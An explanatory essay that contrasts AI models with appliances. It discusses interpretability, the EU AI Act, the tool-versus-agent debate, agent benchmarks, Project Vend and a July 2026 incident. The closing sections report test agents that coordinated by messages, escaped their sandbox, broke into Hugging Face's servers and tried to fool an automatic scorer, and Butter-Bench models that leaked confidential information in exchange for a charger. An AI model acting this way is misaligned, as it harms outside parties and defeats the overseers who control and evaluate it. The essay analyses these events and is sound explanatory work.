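A model's maker has every one of the model's billions of adjustable numbers, and the arithmetic that turns a prompt into a reply is simple enough to teach in a university course. But nobody assigned a job to any of those numbers. Each behaviour depends on a great many of them, and each of those also contributes a little to many other behaviours. Someone who read through all the numbers would therefore still not find the place responsible for bad advice about medicines.

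The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says on its explanatory page *AI Act* that one reason to regulate AI is that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision or took an action. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, have found internal patterns associated with particular concepts and can change a model's replies by altering those patterns, but they are still far from having the equivalent of an appliance's wiring diagram.

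Engineers therefore find faults largely by experiment. They collect bad replies, vary the prompts and guess at what the failures have in common. To repair a fault, they train the model further or put a filter around it. Further training changes many of the model's parameters at once and can spoil behaviour that was fine before. In principle, engineers should then repeat every earlier test, but they have no complete list of what to test.

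Old faults can also come back in new versions. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought developers had left behind. This is one commentator's summary of mostly negative feedback, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more to do to make the new models nice to work with. A dishwasher maker who has fixed a weak hinge can keep the new hinge in the drawings for next year's machine, but a model's developer has no equivalent drawing for carrying a fix into the next version.

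Recall is easier for many AI systems than for dishwashers. Zittrain explained why in his chapter *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008). A toaster stays the same after its sale, but the maker of a tethered device can change it remotely. In 2006 a Texas court ruled on millions of infringing boxes in people's homes, ordering EchoStar, a satellite television company that had lost a patent case, to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote, but EchoStar could have obeyed it by sending out a software update.

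A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, while a dishwasher maker has to trace owners and rely on them to respond. Developers can also cancel a release before launch. According to Live Science, safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But withdrawing a model does not fix it, and its replacement will have its own faults. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

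### Abilities found after release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its announcement stressed programming, computer use and 3D modelling. Users soon connected the model to robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes Astra slicing cucumbers and painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and some brushes. For a short time it led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 robot tasks, ahead of models that other developers had built specially for robots. It did well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that need precision. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said that Astra had "kind of shocked people", though he did not think it was very useful yet. Astra has to pause for seconds at a time before it moves.

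Three programmers at the American company Axion Math connected Astra to the steering and pedals of a Toyota Corolla. After a few attempts, Astra drove the car round a course of cones in a car park. Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro* adds that two rival models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, got no further than halfway. OpenAI may have known more about these abilities than it announced, since a member of its robotics staff carried out the painting experiment, but buyers and regulators learned of them from videos.

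A more systematic test followed in November, in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The company, which compares AI models, gave nine language models, none of them specialised for robotics, control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models wrote and ran code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice runs and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

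GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in its 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package.

The nine models could barely use household appliances. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got a total of only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. In an extra test, seven models broke a dish at least once even though the instructions said it was fragile.

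Other results show how limited these abilities are. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark of complete jobs in simulated workplaces such as cafés and warehouses. None of nine models finished any of its 16 jobs when they had to control a robot's whole body. With free-floating grippers, which avoid most of the mechanical difficulties, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. Software trained specifically for a robot does better with dishes. In January 2026, Figure AI showed its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one four-minute run, though The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates.

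A model's abilities with a robot also depend on how people connect the two. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve, in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. Before release, a developer can test a model only with the software that exists at the time, and somebody else can give the model a new ability a month later by changing only that software.

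### A law built on intended purpose

The European Commission's draft AI law, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), came close to treating AI like an appliance. It adapted EU product-safety rules and sorted systems largely by their intended purpose. A program for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face hardly any. This approach works for systems with a specific purpose, but general-purpose systems "lack a particular intended purpose", according to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023).

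The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed adding them. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) traces the pressure for the change to the language models that appeared in late 2022. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that by then the versatility of these models had made the draft's focus on particular uses outdated.

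The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines these models by their breadth instead of their purpose. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) lists the main elements of the definition, including "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Makers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That figure measures the size of the training run, as a rough stand-in for what the model can do.

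Rules based on a model's breadth can also miss risks from specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a specialised AI model for designing proteins, should face restrictions because of the danger of biological weapons. The Act's rules on systemic risk do not seem to cover ESM3, because they apply only to general-purpose models.

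In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the EU AI Act's timetable. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) give the dates.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content |
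| 2 August 2026 | the Commission can fine those makers |
| 2 December 2026 | a ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit checks |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk duties apply to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices |

The rules that lawmakers added late are therefore already in force, while most of the duties that depend on purpose are still to come.

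According to William Fry, the new ban on sexual images covers any system intended to make them. It also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without major modification, if the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. This second rule resembles a machine designer's duty to consider foreseeable misuse, and it applies to general-purpose image tools. It comes close to requiring Doctorow's computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones. Lawmakers softened the requirement by accepting safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

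*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations itself.

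## From answering questions to taking actions

A system with no fixed job could still be a tool if it only gave answers and left people to act on them. Someone might ask it for a recipe, a legal opinion and a footbridge design, but a person would still have to cook the meal, file the lawsuit or build the bridge. People debated this idea years before language models could be used to test it.

### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

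Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend a small institute that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as an alternative. It scores many possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking the route.

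Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given existing data. An agent then takes that action. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would lead to and which other actions scored well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the step that follows, so they can build either kind of program. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, could run as a tool, and that this should be "our default picture" of it.

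Some people had objected that scoring options well requires data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed and report what other data would help, leaving people to decide whether to collect it. People could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. This is sensible, but a tool could gradually become an agent as people stopped reviewing more of its steps.

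Google Maps recommends a route and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas most appliances act without waiting for approval. A dishwasher's enclosure keeps people safe while it runs. Karnofsky's proposal relies instead on the user's judgment, like that of a driver who sees that a bridge is closed and turns round.

### What a summary leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought "a thing that shows you plans" sounded simple only because it was a phrase in English. A working version would need four components that nobody had explained how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to find good plans without checking every possible plan, and one to explain the chosen plan.

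The comparison with Google Maps is weakest for the last component. A driver can understand a route at a glance, but the full explanation of a chess computer's move is a search through billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may have no way to check that it will work. People could require the system's plans to be understandable, but the system would then choose its explanations partly by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment.

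Developers have since run into a milder form of this problem. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, which rewards replies people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The model was only answering questions at the time. Karnofsky had seen no reason to expect manipulation from a program that merely displays its results, but this holds only if the program isn't trained to please its users.

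Yudkowsky's first component has turned out to be easier than he suggested. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one contributor considered an old thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to be sure of success. The contributor pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense. Training on human writing had given it much of the understanding that earlier writers thought someone would have to program.

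Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally makes suggestions and waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory automatically, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture the same way. He argued that people notice the programs that prompt them for input and overlook the far larger number that don't. Programmers usually leave the person out when getting human advice is more trouble than it is worth.

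### People as the slowest step

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed that point about cost into a general argument that tools will lose to agents. The economic part of it rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part speeds up. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

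1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a job takes an hour, including ten minutes for a person to check the work. Even an infinitely fast machine wouldn't shorten the checking, so the job could never go more than six times faster. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern gives the example of a share-trading program in which human oversight causes half the delay. Its owner can at most double its speed while keeping the overseer, which is a severe disadvantage against rivals who trade without one.

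People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By Gwern's account, human errors decided more and more games from about 2007, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The arithmetic is sound, but how much it matters depends on the job. A trader loses money with every thousandth of a second of delay, while a household loses nothing by waiting for someone to check its grocery order. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. A person ordering food may know that guests are coming on Friday, and a program without that information will order too little however well it reasons.

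Agents also have to be good enough to be worth their cost, as Gwern acknowledges when he expects them to win "unless they're considerably worse". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared agents with people on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each one per cent gain in speed, a figure METR called very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on an entry from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. METR estimated that the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person ranged from zero for the weakest models to $3,300. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Newer models have come out since, but in that test the agents were better value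 than people only for small improvements.

### Choosing what to compute

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. Learning and reasoning involve choices about which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, which part of the input to examine closely, and which experiment to run next. A system that makes these choices well will learn more from the same data. In medicine, a trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern adds, in what he calls a trivial proof, that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps.

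The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it compares performance without counting the damage an agent could do. The word "action" also covers very different things here. When a model gives more weight to one sentence of a document than to another, nothing outside the computer changes, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could do the same. Running a program, searching the web and ordering a laboratory test are actions in the ordinary sense. Gwern's argument is strongest for problems that require new information from the world, and weaker for those that a system can solve by reasoning further from information it already has.

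He also doubts that a tool's effects are limited to what it displays. Google Maps only suggests routes, but when thousands of drivers follow it, their choices change the traffic, and each driver's fastest route can make the whole area slower.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that Gwern was treating a division of labour as a contest. He accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, and did not claim that a person must always approve each action. But he argued that the most efficient known way to turn computing power into intelligence was to train a large model to predict fixed data, and estimated that this stage took 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5. He compared the resulting model to a forklift, with a light adapter added to turn it into a chatbot.

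Those proportions have since changed at some companies. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pretraining. Developers still begin with prediction, though, and Barak's description of the forklift remains a good account of how they build agents. That account offers little reassurance about safety. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but if most of the ability is in the predictor and a small addition makes it an agent, people who want an agent can easily make one.

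### A grocery order, step by step

An agent loop joins them. Suppose a household tells an assistant to reorder the usual groceries for Thursday and spend no more than £80.

| Step | What happens | What a person used to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The software gives the model the request and a list of tools: read past orders, search the shop, fill the basket, pay. | what "the usual" means this week |
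| Plan | The model writes a plan: look up past orders, work out what has run low, fill the basket, check the total, pay. | what to do first and what to skip |
| Tool call | The model produces a line of text naming a tool and its settings, such as "past orders, last eight weeks". The software recognises the line and sends the request to the shop. | where to look |
| Result | The software adds the shop's reply to the text and runs the model again. | whether the reply looks right |
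| Next step | The usual coffee is out of stock. The model picks a dearer brand and drops the washing-up liquid to stay under £80. | which substitute to accept and what to go without |
| Payment | The model calls the payment tool, and the software charges the card. | whether to buy |
| Stop | The model writes a closing message with no tool call, or the software reaches its limit on steps or spending. | when the job is done |

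The middle steps repeat, perhaps twenty times for a full basket. Throughout, the model only continues a text, as a chatbot does. Ordinary software contacts the shop and charges the card, so a developer can add a rule that it must display the basket and wait for approval before paying. The same model is an agent without that rule and close to Karnofsky's tool with it. Developers can also give the model fewer tools, although several agents in 2026 broke into outside systems that their testers had not meant them to access.

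Approving the basket at the end gives the customer back only one of the seven decisions in the table. The customer sees the more expensive coffee, but won't see that the washing-up liquid is missing unless the display lists what the model removed. This is a small example of the problem Yudkowsky describes with summaries.

Small errors also add up. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each of twenty steps right, and one mistake spoils the order, the chance of a correct order is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Agents often do better because they can notice a bad result and try again. They can do so only while the mistake is reversible, which is a good reason to have the person check the order just before payment.

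### Five machines on four scales

Whether a machine counts as an agent is partly a matter of degree. A thermostat turns the heating on by itself and adjusts to what happens, yet nobody worries about it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replace the yes-or-no question with four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is its power to perceive and change its surroundings. Goal complexity is how elaborate its aims can be, including whether it can break them into smaller ones. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it works well. Three household machines and two kinds of AI compare roughly as follows on these dimensions.

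| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | runs one cycle after somebody presses start | strong, but only inside its cabinet | a fixed sequence | one job |
| Thermostat | runs for months unattended | turns one heating system on and off | keeps one number near a target | one job |
| Robot vacuum | starts on a timer and picks its route | moves around and cleans one floor | covers the floor, avoids obstacles, returns to charge | one job in many rooms |
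| Chatbot without tools | replies when somebody writes | produces text; the reader does the rest | can break down complicated questions | very wide |
| Coding agent | can work for hours on one instruction | changes files, runs programs, often uses the internet | sets its own subtasks and revises them | any work that software can reach |

The thermostat is the most autonomous machine in the house and one of the safest, so autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. A chatbot is very general but can't act directly. Giving it tools mainly increases its autonomy and efficacy. A coding agent scores high on all four scales, which no household machine does.

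### What happened to the 2012 prediction

For a while Karnofsky seemed right. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, only wrote answers for people to use. In the 2023 discussion, one contributor credited him with foreseeing such systems early but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because companies were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. The leading developers now all sell agents, and researchers who still want advanced AI without agency, such as those working on Scientist AI, have to design systems that way.

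The best-known measure of the change is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert, not by how long the AI works. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that an expert completes in time *t*, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

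*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very imprecise, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

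In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate.

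Witkin makes a more basic criticism of the tasks in *Against the METR graph*, pointing out that software can score all of them automatically and that mistakes have consequences in very few. In a grocery order, some mistakes do have consequences, and people may not agree on whether the substitute coffee was a good choice.

Companies have begun to publish figures from real work, and these are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Drawing a METR-style curve through the two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours. The 80 per cent horizon is about 16 minutes, because the curve is flat.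 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also got 16 minutes from OpenAI's data after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. A customer who wants an agent to be right four times in five can therefore trust it only with much shorter jobs than the headline figures suggest.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on whole jobs. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the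 best agent still fails on most of the projects.

Agents remain weakest where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. At OpenAI, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them. For now, these systems are often better at reporting what is happening than at acting on it. This gives some support to Karnofsky's preference, although people are still using them as agents.

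### How much people hand over

Measures of ability don't measure how much freedom people give an agent. Anthropic studied this for its coding tool, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had stopped approving every step in advance and instead intervened when something looked wrong. This resembles the gradual removal of reviews that Karnofsky described, but individual users decided when to trust the agent, without an experiment to show that a particular review was unnecessary.

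OpenAI's researchers delegate far more. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents' combined working time per researcher had risen from four hours a day to about 46. By mid-October, over two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Running agents side by side eases the delay that worried Gwern, because one agent can work while another waits for approval, but it leaves the researcher less attention for each.

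*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade American companies to hand control to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in charge for their own reasons.

### A model in charge of a refrigerator

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets on top of it and a tablet for checkout. Project Vend, as they called it, ran for about a month. The model could search the web for products, set prices, keep notes, message customers, and ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

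The shop lost money. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave customers details of a payment account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them below cost. It also offered a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and resumed discounts soon after announcing that it would end them. For about a day around 1 April, it wrote as though it were a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

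The refrigerator worked throughout. A safety inspector would have passed it, and every loss came from decisions that a shopkeeper normally makes.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic had newer models run the shop with better records of costs and customers, and weeks at a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also added a second model as chief executive to enforce discipline, but that model approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. The shop also nearly agreed to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, but an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids trading in onion futures. Anthropic introduced the newer models and tighter procedures together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

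### A model in charge of a robot vacuum

Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (October 2025) gave language models control of a robot vacuum and asked them to deliver butter. The company chose a simple robot so the test would measure planning rather than dexterity. Existing software controlled the wheels, while the model received camera images and chose among commands such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map and sending a message.

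Andon Labs divided the errand into parts and scored each one. The robot had to leave its dock and find the delivered packages, work out from the labels which bag probably held the butter, notice that the person who asked for it had moved, and wait until that person confirmed taking it. Other tests required the model to split a long route into short legs and to complete the whole delivery within fifteen minutes.

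People who controlled the robot through the same interface scored 95 per cent on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 and GPT-5 with 30. A Google model made for robotics scored 27 per cent, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had most trouble with planning routes and detecting that somebody had moved. All of them are now more than a year old, and the models that Artificial Analysis tested in November 2026 were much better at navigating.

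When the robot's battery was running low, Andon Labs also offered a charger in return for a picture of an open laptop that showed confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a blurred picture, though it may not have recognised what was on the screen. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but disclosed where the laptop was. An ordinary robot vacuum with a camera can also have security flaws, but nobody can persuade it to reveal what it has recorded.

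## Keeping the machine inside its boundaries

A dishwasher's walls work because the engineer knows they have to hold water, steam and heat, and can calculate the force of the water on a weak seal. Nothing in the machine looks for a way round the door or tries a different route after a leak. A leak in one dishwasher also doesn't cause a leak in the neighbour's.

An agent's outputs are commands, messages and code, and their effects depend on what receives them. The same line of text may do nothing on one computer and delete files on another, so no single barrier stops every harmful output the way a dishwasher's steel walls stop water. Developers confine agents in a sandbox, an isolated and usually simulated computer that runs the agent's commands and restricts what they can reach. But an agent with no outside connections can do little useful work, so developers leave openings, for instance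 to let it install software. Like other software, the code that controls these openings has flaws.

The chance of finding a gap in the sandbox also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If the agents can pass messages to each other, once one finds a gap, all of them can use it.

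### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, though nobody had told them to.

The ExploitGym test measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work without internet access or contact with the others. To measure the models' full ability, it left out some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. An agent would need much the same skill to get out of the sandbox as it needed for the test.

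On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

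OpenAI took a week to notice its part in this. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents only after a separate alert on 19 July. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

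Attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read the test's published paper and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool one. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

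METR inferred this motive from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR thought the two motives often overlapped.

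These counts are rough. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR took no payment and stated that OpenAI had made no undisclosed removals that were important to METR's conclusions.

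### A faulty test and a persistent machine

In September 2026, Kaplan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the public got its picture of the incident from science fiction. He accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage, and compares them to a toy whose maker did not realise a child could choke on it. But he denies that anything broke out. He thinks the test environment failed and the people responsible were drawing attention away from their own incompetence and negligence. He also rejects the idea of a thousand conspirators. He says OpenAI ran one program many times, which is no stranger than giving it the same problems one after another. He objects to any wording that attributes intentions to such programs.

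Much of the evidence supports him. OpenAI did not run its usual monitors of models' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving models ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

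The test was defective. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI's staff had also missed warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and one internal team noticed the notes and forbidden internet access late that month. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage in early July, the company repaired the damaged service, which erased the agents' messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and new messages appeared the next day.

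METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that looked far too terse to make sense on their own. Kaplan's point about copies perhaps explains this, since the sender and the reader were the same or similar models with similar tasks. The agents in the attack ran on two models. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

But Kaplan is wrong to call the idea of collaboration ridiculous. Copies of one program can still affect each other, as two copies of a chess program do when they play a game. METR found agents dividing up work, giving each other assignments and vetoing plans. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments for the others, giving up what they took to be a slim chance of passing their own task. Separate runs of a program need a channel between them to do this,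 and the agents had made that channel themselves.

The agents got past OpenAI's controls by exploiting flaws that OpenAI did not know about. A better sandbox might have stopped them, but their search for a passing score explains why they kept trying one route after another. They turned to Hugging Face when it looked useful, and their interest fell partly because the attack had revealed nothing helpful about the scorer. Many recognised in their reasoning that they had gone beyond the task, including one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

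OpenAI's account of its own agents is closer to this view than to Kaplan's. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and stresses that no human directed the agents' actions. It traces some of the behaviour to training, where models had sometimes been rewarded after probing or breaking into parts of their environment that were unrelated to the task. Such probing became more common as training went on. One of the outside investigators goes further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, saying that people might not get another such warning.

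Still, the agents did not all follow a single plan. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and a few refused to take part. While the break-in continued, one agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR found plenty of reasoning about deceiving the automatic scorer but very little about deceiving people. It also found no agent that tried to alert a person to what was happening.

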